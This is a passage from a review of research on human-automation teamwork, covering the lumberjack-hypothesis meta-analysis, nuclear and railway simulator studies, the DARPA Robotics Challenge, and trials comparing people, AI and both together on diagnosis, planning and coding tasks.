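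## Meta-analysis and simulator studies of the degree of automation

The agent in Blocks World for Teams never made a mistake, so the experiment couldn't show what happens when a machine people rely on fails. Human-factors researchers have studied such failures mostly in simulated control tasks. They describe the machines by their degree of automation. A machine has a higher degree of automation if it takes over a later stage of a task (for example, choosing an action as well as analysing information) or does more within a stage.

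Their best-known prediction is the lumberjack hypothesis, named after the idea that taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, give the example of a system that helps surgeons navigate during an operation. While the system works, a more automated version should make surgeons faster and more accurate and reduce their workload. If it fails, surgeons who relied on that version should do worse than those who relied on a less automated one.

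The proposed cause is a loss of situation awareness, which Endsley defines as perceiving what is going on, understanding it and predicting what will happen next. According to National Academies slides, people look less at a process once a machine is handling it, so they may not notice when the machine goes wrong. Situation awareness overlaps with observability, but an operator who has stopped looking can be unaware even when the machine displays everything they need.

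### What the meta-analysis measured

Linda Onnasch, Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey tested the hypothesis in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. Few of the experiments reported how large their effects were, so the team ranked the conditions within each experiment instead. One condition outranked another only if the difference between them was statistically significant, and otherwise the two tied. The team then calculated Kendall's tau, which runs from 1, if performance improves with every increase in automation, to −1, if it gets worse every time. With ties in performance, the formula is:

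$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{N(N - T)}}$$

Here *N* is the number of pairs of conditions, *C* the number in which the more automated condition did better, *D* the number in which it did worse, and *T* the number of ties. If the most automated of three autopilots does better than the other two, which don't differ significantly, then *N* = 3, *C* = 2, *D* = 0 and *T* = 1, so tau is 2/√6, or about 0.82.

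Averaged across experiments, the results fit the hypothesis:

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | Published p (one-tailed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Performance after it broke down and people took over | 9 | −0.34 | 0.031 |
| Workload as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |

The benefit in routine work is the best-supported finding. The evidence on workload is weaker than the table suggests, because the published test statistic (*t* = −1.28 with 12 experiments) corresponds to a p of about 0.11, not 0.056. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) notes that some earlier studies found partial automation bad for drivers' mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving.

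Tau measures how consistently performance rises or falls, but not by how much. A one-second increase in the time operators take to respond to a failure counts the same as a ten-minute increase if both are statistically significant. Treating non-significant differences as ties also means that an experiment too small to detect an effect counts as evidence of no effect.

Another problem is that the team measured situation awareness partly by asking people what they knew and partly by counting some errors, such as following a machine's wrong advice, as signs of lost awareness. Handling a failure badly could therefore itself count as lost awareness, which makes it harder to show that lost awareness *causes* people to handle failures badly.

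The team's most specific advice was that designers who worry about failures should keep people at least partly involved in choosing and carrying out actions. Six experiments compared automation that only gathered or analysed information with automation that also helped choose what to do. Only two of them measured performance after a breakdown, with an average tau of −0.90, and members of the meta-analysis team had run both. The advice may be right, but it needs much more evidence.

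Most participants in the 18 experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning point out that only four experiments used anyone else, and that these show little sign of the trade-off. More automation improved routine performance in one, worsened it in another and made no significant difference in two. Only one of the four, a study of air traffic controllers, measured how people coped after a breakdown, and it found no significant effect.

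### Licensed crews in a nuclear plant simulator

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the hypothesis by reanalysing a 2002 experiment from the Halden Reactor Project, an international research programme based in Norway. Eight licensed crews of three worked in a full-scope simulator, which models a whole nuclear power plant. They followed operating procedures once by hand and once with each of three degrees of automation.

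In each scenario, the crew first spent about half an hour testing the plant's pressure relief system. One relief valve stuck open, and the crew was supposed to close a second valve to block it. A disturbance followed, such as a leak, and then the reactor shut down automatically. Both times the relief system came into use again and the crew had to deal with the stuck valve. The valve that stuck and the cause of the disturbance varied between scenarios.

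The degree of automation had no significant effect on how quickly crews responded, how well they did the task or how heavy they found the workload. But situation awareness *rose* with automation, and this trend accounted for about 30% of the variation in scores (p = 0.01). The researchers measured situation awareness by asking operators after each scenario how important each of eight process parameters had been, and comparing their answers with those of plant experts.

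The operators' opinions fit the hypothesis better. Operators reported significantly more difficulty cooperating with the system and staying in the loop with more automation, according to Jamieson and Skraaning's 2018 slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*.

The slides also describe a similar experiment in a French simulator. Automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no significant effect on workload, situation awareness or the handling of failures. This is weak evidence that automation can help without drawbacks, because, judging by the statistics, there were only six participants. Most were engineers rather than licensed operators, and they worked alone.

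In another study of nuclear procedures, Tao compared paper, electronic and computer-based emergency procedures and found that the most automated kind gave good performance and a lower mental workload but reduced operators' situation awareness. The kind of work therefore can't by itself explain why awareness rose at Halden, but the way awareness was measured might.

### The dispute over the simulator study

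Wickens and his co-authors replied that Jamieson and Skraaning hadn't properly tested the hypothesis. Their most basic objection was that the valve had failed while the procedure system kept working. A more automated procedure system that works could easily help a crew deal with a broken valve. They would have tested a procedure system that suddenly stopped or recommended a wrong step.

They also thought the questionnaire measured knowledge of the plant more than awareness of its current state. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether it is open. The study didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't show a trade-off between performance in routine work and performance during failures. Wickens and colleagues thought the operators' complaints deserved more weight, and that eight crews might be too few to reveal a difference.

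The objection that there were too few crews is strong. With eight crews, a simple comparison of two conditions has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.2 standard deviations, which is very large. Jamieson and Skraaning responded in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) by adding data from two more scenarios. They estimated the power of this larger analysis at 94%, and the effects on response time and task performance were still far from significant (p = 0.78 and 0.70). This makes a large effect unlikely in this simulator, but it doesn't answer the objection that the procedure system never failed.

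They took up that objection in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), which argues that researchers define automation failure either too narrowly or too broadly. The paper uses three aviation incidents to challenge the narrow definition. If a faulty sensor misleads an autopilot, for instance, the autopilot may do what its designers intended and still endanger the aircraft. The *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* invited commentaries on the paper, and fifteen followed.

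In her commentary, Endsley agreed that a stuck valve was a fair example of the failures operators face, but supported the other four objections. She added that after the first scenario, the crews probably expected a valve to stick. This matters because, according to NASA slides on the lumberjack hypothesis, automation does the most harm the first time it fails. She also argued that asking about awareness at the end of a scenario could miss confusion that the crew had already cleared up.

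Skraaning and Jamieson replied that they had randomised the order of the conditions, and that crews varied widely in whether and when they thought of closing the second valve, even when they had seen the problem before. They defended the questionnaire as suited to experienced operators who keep track of a recurring fault, and said no measure of situation awareness had been sufficiently validated for their field. Researchers also disagree about how well such measures predict performance. *Human factors and ergonomics a vital profession for today and the future* (2025) defends the concept of situation awareness against critics who say the measures are poor predictors.

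Endsley cited a list of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents involving automation to show that the problem also occurs outside laboratories. She classed 58% of them as cases where the crew was out of the loop or had lost situation awareness. This is good evidence that trained crews can lose track of what the automation is doing, with serious results. But every case on the list involved automation, so we can't tell from it whether less automation would have led to fewer accidents.

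Endsley also suggested that the Halden display may have shown the crews so clearly what the automation was doing that it prevented the expected harm. Skraaning and Jamieson replied that the hypothesis predicts harm from more automation in general, so factors it leaves out can't be used to defend it. They are right about the hypothesis in its simple form, but if Endsley is right about the display, a designer needs to know what the display shows as well as the degree of automation.

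### Signallers who steered the automation with reminders

In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2015) asked six expert signallers from a large London signal box to direct trains in a simulator of the area they knew. At the lowest level of automation, the signallers set every route by hand. At the middle level, trains followed fixed routes unless the signaller changed them. At the highest level, software chose routes from the timetable and resolved conflicts between trains. Each session lasted 30 minutes, and halfway through, the researchers simulated the closure of a platform at a busy station.

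| Level of automation | Average performance score | Standard deviation | Workload before closure (1–9) | Workload after closure (1–9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 75.2% | 4.0 | 4.40 | 5.52 |
| Medium | 81.8% | 5.0 | 3.31 | 4.37 |
| High | 84.8% | 1.9 | 1.77 | 3.69 |

Scores varied less than half as much at the highest level of automation as at the other levels. The highest level also had the highest average score, but the difference from the middle level wasn't significant, and two signallers did better at the middle level. With only six participants, neither result is very precise.

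When the platform closed, workload jumped most at the highest level of automation, because signallers who had mostly been watching suddenly had to route trains themselves. It still stayed lower than at the other levels, which is evidence against the idea that more automation must leave people worse off when conditions change. But this is a limited test of the lumberjack hypothesis, because the software kept running, the researchers didn't measure situation awareness, and the simulator gave only one score for the whole session, which doesn't show how well the signallers did after the closure.

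For a designer, the most interesting result is that signallers used electronic "reminders" far more with the automatic system than at the other levels. Signallers could place these on parts of the track to stop any train being sent there, and they were meant mainly as safety devices. Balfe and colleagues interpret their heavier use as an easy way of directing the automation, a form of directability that the signallers had found for themselves. They also note that their model of automation levels leaves out feedback, how understandable a system is and how people interact with it, any of which could have influenced the results.

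### Levels or the three requirements

If the lumberjack hypothesis holds, autonomy levels predict something a designer needs to know, contrary to the objection that levels can compare designs only after someone has built them. The designer would still have to weigh the gain against the harm. Suppose more automation saves *b* minutes whenever it works and costs *c* extra minutes whenever it fails. It saves time overall if the chance of failure, *p*, satisfies:

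$$p < \frac{b}{b + c}$$

If more automation saves two minutes on an ordinary job but a failure adds three hours, it saves time overall only if it fails less than about once in 91 jobs. The meta-analysis can't provide the time saved (*b*) or lost (*c*), because tau doesn't measure the size of an effect. This calculation also doesn't help if a single failure could kill someone.

The three requirements suggest that the harm may instead have arisen because more automated machines tended to give people less information and to be harder to correct. In another of the commentaries, *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024), Mumaw argues that human-factors specialists should concentrate on how the interface conveys what automation is doing, including when it works as designed but still causes trouble. Onnasch's team found no sign that better displays softened the trade-off,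 but had too few experiments to rule it out. None of the 18 experiments let people practise with failures during training, so the meta-analysis can't show whether such training would help.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying the degree of automation and the support for the three requirements independently. For example, operators could use a procedure system that only recommends steps or one that also carries them out. Each system would have a version that shows only the current step and a version that also shows its reasons and next steps and lets operators correct it midway. If the degree of automation explains the harm, failures should be harder to handle with the system that carries out steps, by about the same amount in both versions. If poor support for the three requirements explains it, that difference should shrink or disappear in the version that shows more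 and accepts corrections. Both explanations could be partly true, and the results would show how much each contributes.

The system itself would have to fail, preferably only once per crew and without warning, after the crew has worked normally for long enough to measure its routine performance. Just before the failure, the researchers could pause the simulator and ask the crew about the plant's current state. A second experiment could vary whether crews had practised with failures.

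Such experiments would need many more participants than the simulator studies so far. It takes about 34 crews, each tested under two conditions, to detect a difference of half a standard deviation between the conditions, and it would take many more to detect that good support halves such a difference. Licensed operators are scarce, and Balfe's team could get only six signallers because the signal box was short of staff. Slides from the Halden Project (2024) describe newer, small-scale simulator experiments on automation failure that test operators one at a time. These could make larger samples easier to get, but they would not show how crew members catch each other's mistakes.

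## The DARPA Robotics Challenge: a competition between designs

Each team in the DARPA Robotics Challenge decided for itself how a robot and its operators would share the work, so the competition compared whole designs, whereas simulator studies usually compare versions of one machine. DARPA wanted robots that could enter places too dangerous for people, such as the damaged nuclear plant at Fukushima. The team from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), which included Matthew Johnson, based its entry on Coactive Design. The team finished first or second in every round, as Johnson, Shrewsbury and colleagues recount in *Team IHMC's Lessons Learned from the DARPA Robotics Challenge* (2017).

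| Round | What teams had to do | IHMC's place |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual round, June 2013 | Three tasks with a simulated robot, five runs at each | First |
| Trials, December 2013 | Eight separate tasks with a real robot, 30 minutes for each | Second |
| Finals, June 2015 | Eight tasks with a real robot, all within an hour | Second |

The contest is the main field evidence for Coactive Design, because the method's developers didn't choose the tasks, the opponents or the scoring.

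Twenty-six teams from eight countries qualified for the virtual round, according to Johnson and colleagues. Each controlled a simulated Atlas, a humanoid robot made by Boston Dynamics. The robot had to walk over mud, hills and debris, connect a hose and turn on a valve, and drive a car along a road with obstacles. Each run was worth four points, for a maximum of 60. IHMC scored 52, and Worcester Polytechnic Institute came second with 39. Both teams' robots fell 12 times, while those of the other seven teams in the published results each fell 16 to 29 times.

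### Using scarce bandwidth for teamwork

DARPA limited the data that operators and robots could exchange, saying it wanted to encourage autonomous solutions. Johnson and colleagues accepted a lower bandwidth score in return for the benefits of teamwork. At the tightest limit, an operator could send only 64 bits per second. IHMC's engineers compressed the command for moving a hand or foot to about that size, so the operator could send roughly one a second, according to IHMC's *DARPA Robotics Challenge (DRC) Using Human-Machine Teamwork to Perform Disaster Response* (2017). The robot's computer sent back only the parts of its laser map that had changed, with the finest detail close to the robot, where the operator needed to see the hose.

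The sacrifice was small. On the contest's measure of saved bandwidth, the nine listed teams scored between 76 and 99, and IHMC scored 95.

### Picking up the hose

In the hose task, the robot, Atlas, had to lift a hose from a table, attach it to a spigot and turn a valve. Atlas couldn't recognise the hose, so the operator dragged a virtual hose over the real one on the screen. The team's scripts, which were recorded sequences of movements, ran relative to this virtual hose, so they still worked if the table was in a different place. When Atlas's estimate of its own position drifted, the virtual hose slid off the real one. The operator could see this and drag the virtual hose back, which happened 34 times in the five runs.

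The team's first grasping script ran without pausing and proved too brittle, so the team rebuilt it twice before the competition. Previewing each movement made the robot more observable and predictable, and letting the operator change, repeat or skip a movement made it directable.

During the competition, the team used 50 scripts in its five hose runs, and half of them ran without intervention. In an average run, the operator paused a script nine times to check on the robot and corrected seven movements. Eight scripts still failed, but the team recovered from all eight by trying again or using a different approach. If any failure had ended the run, and failures were independent, the chance of getting through ten scripts would have been:

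$$\left(\frac{42}{50}\right)^{10} \approx 0.17$$

This is only a rough illustration, since some of the scripts may have been second attempts. IHMC in fact earned 19 of the task's 20 available points, losing the other when the robot fell and ended up under the table.

The operator gave 99% of arm commands by dragging a virtual arm, which turned green if the robot could reach the position and red if it couldn't. For the remaining 1%, the operator set the arm's joints individually. Johnson and colleagues say that three of the five runs would have failed without this option, so a designer who looked only at how often people used each control would probably have underestimated its importance.

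The hose task is better evidence for the three requirements than the final ranking, because the same team built all three versions of the script for the same robot. But Johnson and colleagues say only that the first version had "many frustrating failures", so it is hard to tell how much each change helped. They also didn't compare their solution with giving the robot a way to check its own grasp. They acknowledge that a creative designer could have invented the same features without Coactive Design, but think the method has the advantage that other designers can repeat it.

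The team did worst at driving, with 13 of 20 points. It had written software for autonomous driving but ran out of time to make it work in the competition's simulator, so the operator steered with the arrow keys. Six of the seven lost points came from two runs in which the team struggled to get the robot ready to drive, so they are weak evidence on whether a person or a machine should steer. In another run, the car left the road at a sharp turn and had to back up to avoid a building. The automatic method for engaging reverse failed because leaving the road had jolted the robot out of position. The operator could see what was wrong and engaged reverse another way.

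### From simulation to a real robot

In the trials, teams controlled real robots over a connection whose delay alternated between a tenth of a second and a full second. The tasks included opening doors, closing valves and cutting a hole in a wall. IHMC came second even though it skipped driving and scored nothing on the ladder, which it had never attempted before. On the valve task, its robot fell because the team forgot to make it stand up before walking, even though they knew that squatting strained its weak knees.

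By the finals, IHMC had a crew of four for one robot. Only the main operator sent it commands. A co-pilot read out reminders from a checklist based on mistakes made during practice, while two others planned the run. On the first day, the robot fell twice and completed seven of the eight tasks. It fell on the cinder blocks because the crew hadn't realised that a large step down required a different posture. It fell again on the stairs, where the crew was rushing, the climbing software had a bug, and the robot was swaying, possibly because of the earlier fall.

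The crew fixed the bug and went more slowly on the second day. The robot completed all eight tasks in 50 minutes and 26 seconds. The team finished second to South Korea's KAIST and won $1 million. Only three robots completed all eight tasks within the hour, according to Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *DARPA Challenge Lessons Feed New Projects*.

### What researchers outside the team found

Researchers looked for patterns across the teams in two studies. In *Analysis of human-robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Trials*, Yanco and colleagues (2015) found that teams with more sensor fusion, fewer operators and more automation tended to perform better. Sensor fusion means combining data from several sensors, for example by placing a camera image inside a three-dimensional map.

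Norton, Ober and colleagues observed 20 of the 23 teams at the finals in their control rooms for *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (2017). They classified how each team controlled its robot and compared this with the team's attempts, times and critical incidents. Teams tended to do better if they balanced the operator's capabilities with the robot's, and if they combined sensor data in several ways that could be viewed from different positions.

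The finding about balance is the closest either study comes to supporting Coactive Design. The finding about sensor fusion supports observability, and IHMC's interface did combine a live camera image with a map the operator could view from any angle. The association with more automation in the trials can be consistent with the finding about balance, even though it seems to point the other way. If most robots can do very little alone, adding automation may improve the balance. But both studies are correlational, and a skilled, well-funded team would probably have better automation, better displays and a better robot.

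For *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues asked teams to explain their own successes and failures. The researchers belonged to WPI-CMU, one of IHMC's rivals, so they had no obvious reason to favor IHMC's method. They found that each of the top six teams had made a major operator error, which led to a fall, a reset, a long delay or a failed task. They concluded that the operators were responsible for the robots' good performance, but also for many of the failures.

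Atkeson and colleagues considered human-robot interaction the most cost-effective area for further research, although these findings could also be taken as an argument for removing the operator. Their own robot stopped when its software detected that it was close to losing its balance, which gave the operator time to step in and prevented several falls in practice and in the contest. Their team, WPI-CMU, was the only one to attempt every task without a fall or a reset, according to ASME's *5 Lessons from the DARPA Robotics Challenge*, and it scored 14 of 16 points over the two days. The team deliberately worked slowly and finished its first run about 30 seconds before the time limit.

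Atkeson and colleagues wanted simpler interfaces, and suggested that the best one might be a large green "go" button and an even larger red "stop" button. This is hard to reconcile with IHMC's need for a rarely used arm control in three runs out of five. It also conflicts with Atkeson and colleagues' own finding that operators across the teams wanted to control robots at many levels, from single joints to whole tasks, and to switch quickly between them. An interface could perhaps hide the detailed controls until the operator needs them, but an operator under time pressure might then forget they exist.

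The contest also showed a danger of relying on a person who may become unreachable. WPI-CMU lost contact with its robot for at least six minutes on the second day, while the robot was standing safely in front of the stairs. As Atkeson and colleagues understood it, CHIMP, the robot of Carnegie Mellon's other team, lost contact while driving and crashed the car. They thought CHIMP could easily have stopped by itself. A designer who plans for joint work must also decide what the robot does when it loses contact with its partner.

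### How much credit Coactive Design deserves

The designers of IHMC's entry were judging their own method when they attributed the result to it. The scores are reliable, since DARPA set the tasks, but they measure the whole entry rather than the method alone. If all 26 teams in the virtual round had been equally good, each would have had about a 4% chance of winning, but they weren't, and a strong team might have won with a different method. The later rounds add less evidence than they seem to, because many of the same people competed again with software they had developed for the first round.

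Walking skill is the most plausible rival explanation. IHMC already had expertise in walking robots and chose to work on walking first. In the virtual round, it scored all 20 points for walking. The operator chose a path, with on-screen colours marking risky footsteps, but the robot kept its own balance. Coactive Design may deserve some credit for directing effort to balance, since Johnson and colleagues had concluded that the operator could do little to help with it. But the team would probably have built a good walking controller anyway.

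Practice also mattered. Before the virtual round, anyone who wanted to operate the robot had to repeat a task many times and show that they could reliably earn full points. They had to pass again whenever the software changed. The team also built practice courses with stickier mud and steeper hills. Johnson (2015) lists reliable hardware and solid software practices among the lessons of the trials, alongside walking and design for teamwork. Nobody reran the contest with the same robot, the same walking software and equally practised operators but a different way of sharing the work, so there is no good way to separate these causes.

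The rival designs were also too similar for the competition to test autonomy against interdependence. Atkeson and colleagues found that no robot in the finals was either fully autonomous or fully remote-controlled, and that the top teams using Atlas had much in common. Operators usually pointed out objects, while the robots planned and carried out the movements. According to The Robot Report, the leader of Tartan Rescue, which came third with CHIMP, described an approach similar to IHMC's, in which the robot and the human each did what they were good at. That sounds as much like a Fitts list as like Coactive Design. After the trials, DARPA also asked for other teams to be allowed to use IHMC's software, according to Studeri's *IHMC's 'Running Man' is second best in robotics competition*. If any did, the designs in the finals would have been even more alike.

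The robots of the time also couldn't have done these tasks alone. Atkeson and colleagues say that none could follow an instruction such as "turn this valve a full circle" by finding the valve and working out how to turn it. The contest is therefore good evidence that a team can do very well by supporting joint work when its robot has many hard dependencies. It couldn't test whether the same support would still be worthwhile if a robot could reliably do the whole job.

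IHMC itself wanted more autonomy after the finals, and spent another year developing behaviours the robot could carry out alone, such as finding balls on the floor and picking them up. Each behaviour kept what the team called a "coactive layer", which showed the operator what the robot was doing and planned to do. If the operator saw a misplaced footstep, they could pause the robot, move the footstep and let the robot continue. They could also tell the robot where an object was if they had already spotted it, though the robot could search for it alone.

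## Trials that compare people with AI, people alone and AI alone

Language models can finish many jobs without help, unlike the robots in the DARPA contest. So researchers can give the same task to a person, an AI, and both together, and compare the results.

### Why a trial needs three arms

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe an experiment in which people classified pictures of birds or judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Some of them saw an AI's prediction before they answered. The percentages show how often the answers were right:

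| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

In both tasks, people did better with the AI than without it, so a trial that didn't test the AI alone would have favoured the combination both times. But the AI alone was better at spotting fake reviews, and giving people the final say lowered accuracy by four percentage points.

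Synergy means that a combination does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. If *H* is the person's score, *A* the AI's and *T* the score of the two together, then:

$$\text{synergy} = T - \max(H, A)$$

Synergy was 9 points for the birds (90 − 81) and −4 points for the reviews (69 − 73). Vaccaro and colleagues use the term "augmentation" for the weaker result, in which a person with AI beats only the person alone.

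An organisation may want to keep a person involved for legal, ethical or safety reasons, even when synergy is negative. It may also need more than a slight positive synergy, because people's time is expensive. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) therefore sets a required improvement over the person alone and another over the AI alone, and would keep the combination only if it meets both. The paper points out that a company whose engineers already supervise a coding agent sees only the joint result, and has to repeat some of the work to find out how the engineers or the agent would have done alone.

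### What the meta-analyses found

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, when few people had worked with a language-model agent. They measured effects with Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores, expressed in standard deviations and corrected for small samples.

| Comparison | Average *g* |
|---|---|
| Together against the person alone | 0.64 |
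| Together against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| – in tasks that involved choosing between options | −0.27 |
| – in tasks that involved creating something | 0.19 |
| – when the AI was better alone | −0.54 |
| – when the person was better alone | 0.46 |

The gain in creative tasks could be due to chance, since it is based on only 34 effect sizes, but the difference in results between creative tasks and decision tasks was statistically significant.

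In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. People who are worse than the AI have a harder job, because they improve on its results only if they overrule it mostly when it is wrong. If an AI is right 90% of the time, someone who overrules it at random rejects nine right answers for every wrong one.

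These experiments were therefore mostly about taking advice, which is a small part of joint activity. Only three assigned separate subtasks to the person and the AI in advance. Those three showed positive synergy on average (*g* = 0.22), but the result could easily be chance (p = 0.49).

In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated their analysis for generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, they used AI agents to find experiments and extract the numbers from 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). Without outlying experiments, the second difference shrank to −0.20, so its direction is more certain than its size. Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes came from experiments that also tested the AI alone.

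In this newer set, experiments that divided the work between person and AI showed more synergy than the others (p = 0.031). The interdependence view would predict this, but the support is weak because the researchers tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed from the rest in other ways.

Neither meta-analysis classified experiments by the three requirements, although both looked at explanations, which can make an AI more observable. Explanations made no significant difference in the older experiments. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed the same 74 papers and offers a possible reason. It found that most experiments overlooked ways of helping people learn, such as telling them whether their answers had been right. Explanations were associated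 with positive synergy when participants got such feedback and with negative synergy when they didn't. People may need to see whether an AI's answers were right before they can predict its mistakes. This too is a comparison across experiments, and the paper calls the overall benefit of feedback tentative.

### Doctors with and without a language model

Medicine has some of the clearest three-way comparisons. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2024 trial in which Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians written cases to diagnose. Those who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those with only their usual resources. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, though *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* cautions that the comparison with the model alone was exploratory. The trial also did little more than give physicians access to a chatbot.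 Goh and colleagues suggested that the physicians had written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the review points out that the trial tested neither explanation.

*From Tool to Teammate* reports a trial in which 70 clinicians worked with a customised GPT system. The clinician and the AI each assessed the case, then the AI wrote a synthesis that noted where they agreed and disagreed and commented on each point. Clinicians averaged 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when it gave its opinion second, compared with 75% when they used traditional resources. The AI alone scored 90%, which wasn't significantly different from the clinicians' scores in either workflow.

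These clinicians gained seven to ten points from the AI, while Goh's physicians gained about two. The synthesis may explain some of the difference, since it shows a doctor exactly where to look again. But the two studies used different cases and AI systems, and both workflows in this trial included the synthesis. The trial varied who spoke first, which isn't one of the three requirements. To test observability, researchers would have to give every clinician the AI's opinion but withhold the synthesis from some.

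Khosravi and Huo reanalysed two studies in which clinicians read chest X-rays or assessed possible melanomas, with and without AI. In all six settings, covering 8,723 readings, clinicians did better with the AI than without it, and the AI alone did better still. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites earlier research in which radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight and treated it as independent of their own. Two judgements based on the same image aren't independent, so a radiologist who treats them as if they were will be overconfident when the two agree.

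### Conversation and one-way advice

Synergy does occur when people can talk with the AI, at least on some tasks. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) used data from 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a language model. People alone got 55.5% right. GPT-4o alone got 71%, and a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, got 39%. After adjusting for question difficulty and participants' ability, Riedl and Weidmann estimate that GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and Llama by 16. People with GPT-4o also did better than GPT-4o alone. They improved even on questions that the AI couldn't solve alone, so they weren't just copying its answers.

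Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same analysis to an older dataset, in which 1,621 people either worked alone or received an AI's answer and explanation without being able to reply. On every question the AI got wrong, people who saw its answer did worse than people who worked alone. In a conversation, someone who suspects a mistake can question the answer and steer the AI towards a better one, which is a form of directability. This may explain why the results differed, but the two datasets also involved different tasks and AI systems. A proper test would give the same people the same model with and without the chance to reply.

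The study also supports Clark's distinction between playing alone and playing a duet. Skill at working with the AI correlated with skill at working alone (up to 0.64), but the researchers estimate that at least 38% of the variation in skill with the AI was separate from solo skill. People who were better at working out what information the AI had did better with it, but no better alone. A company that picks its best solo performers to supervise agents may therefore overlook some of the employees who work best with agents.

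### Agents in a shared workspace

Answering questions in a chat is still far from working with an agent. In *Collaborative Gym*, Shao, Samuel and colleagues (2024) built a workspace where a person and an agent can edit the same document and message each other at any time. Ninety-nine people used it to plan trips, write the related-work sections of research papers or analyse tables of data. The agent ran on a version of GPT-4o that is now more than two years old. For comparison, an agent that couldn't talk to anyone did each task from the opening request alone.

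Users preferred the joint result for 86% of the travel plans, 74% of the analyses and 66% of the related-work sections, with 50 sessions for each task. Part of this advantage probably came from information that users could give the collaborating agent. A traveller who hates museums can tell that agent, while an agent working alone has to guess. Users may also have favoured results they had helped to make. Because nobody did the tasks without an agent, the trial shows that the teams did better than the agent alone, but not that they achieved synergy.

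Shao and colleagues also ran a version in which a language model played the user and each session had a limit of 30 steps. The collaborating agents generally produced better work when they finished, but they finished less often. With GPT-4o, the best collaborating agent delivered 73.5% of its travel plans, with an average score of 0.667. The agent working alone delivered 87.3%, with an average of 0.591. If an undelivered plan counts as zero, working alone comes out slightly ahead:

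$$0.735 \times 0.667 \approx 0.49 \qquad 0.873 \times 0.591 \approx 0.52$$

By the same calculation, collaboration scores higher for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.64 against 0.57. The effort of coordinating, which Klein and colleagues warned about, can therefore cancel the benefit of collaboration for one model but not for another. In the sessions with real people, the people made sure that every team delivered a result.

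A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closest of these trials to varying the three requirements. It tested two versions of a system with the same agent. In one, the person and the agent took turns, and the person was locked out while the agent worked. In the other, each was notified of the other's changes and could step in at any time, so the person could follow and redirect the agent's work. For each of two tasks, 20 people with professional experience compared the versions, and 70% preferred the one without turns. Their satisfaction rose from 3.55 to 3.95 out of 5 for travel planning and from 3.55 to 4.25 for data analysis. The quality of the work hardly changed, rising from 0.81 to 0.84 for travel and from 0.79 to 0.81 for data analysis. RescueBot's communication also benefited the people more clearly than it improved the team's results.

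In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) ran a much larger trial, also with GPT-4o. They randomly paired each of 2,234 people with another person or an agent and gave each team 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. The agent could see the workspace, send messages, and edit the text and images, but only people could submit an ad.

People with an agent submitted 50% more ads each. Independent raters scored their text 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale and their images 0.14 points lower. Their ads were also more alike. Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where people saw them 4.9 million times, and found no significant difference between the two kinds of team in clicks, cost per click or reading time.

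The 50% difference is in ads per person. The published totals imply about 5.8 ads for each person with an agent and 3.85 for each person with a human partner, so two people together made about 7.7, more than one person with an agent. The trial had no arm in which people worked alone, and Ju and Aral acknowledge that we don't know how many ads a person would have made that way. If the number were also 5.8, the agent would have added nothing to the count. There was no AI-alone arm either, and an agent allowed to submit its own ads might have made far more than any team.

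All the agents had the same view of the workspace and the same abilities, so the trial didn't vary the three requirements. Among people with an agent, those who talked more about the task made better ads, and those who socialised more made worse ones. But people chose how to talk, so the task-focused messages may not have caused the better ads.

### Agents and professionals on the same work

*CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) made all three comparisons in software development. It gave 45 developers programming tasks complicated by vague requirements, diagrams or poorly documented old code. Language models alone passed 0.67% of the time, developers alone 18.89%, and developers with a coding agent 31.11%, a synergy of about 12 points over developers alone.

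However, Luo and colleagues built the tasks to produce this pattern. They accepted a task template only if a standard model solved at most 5% of its tasks and each of several leading models solved at most 10%. The trial is good evidence that developers can help an agent past an obstacle it can't overcome alone, which is a hard dependency. It doesn't show how common such obstacles are in ordinary work, and newer models may overcome many of them. The study also compared four levels of human intervention, which is closer to varying autonomy than to varying what the developer could see, predict or change.

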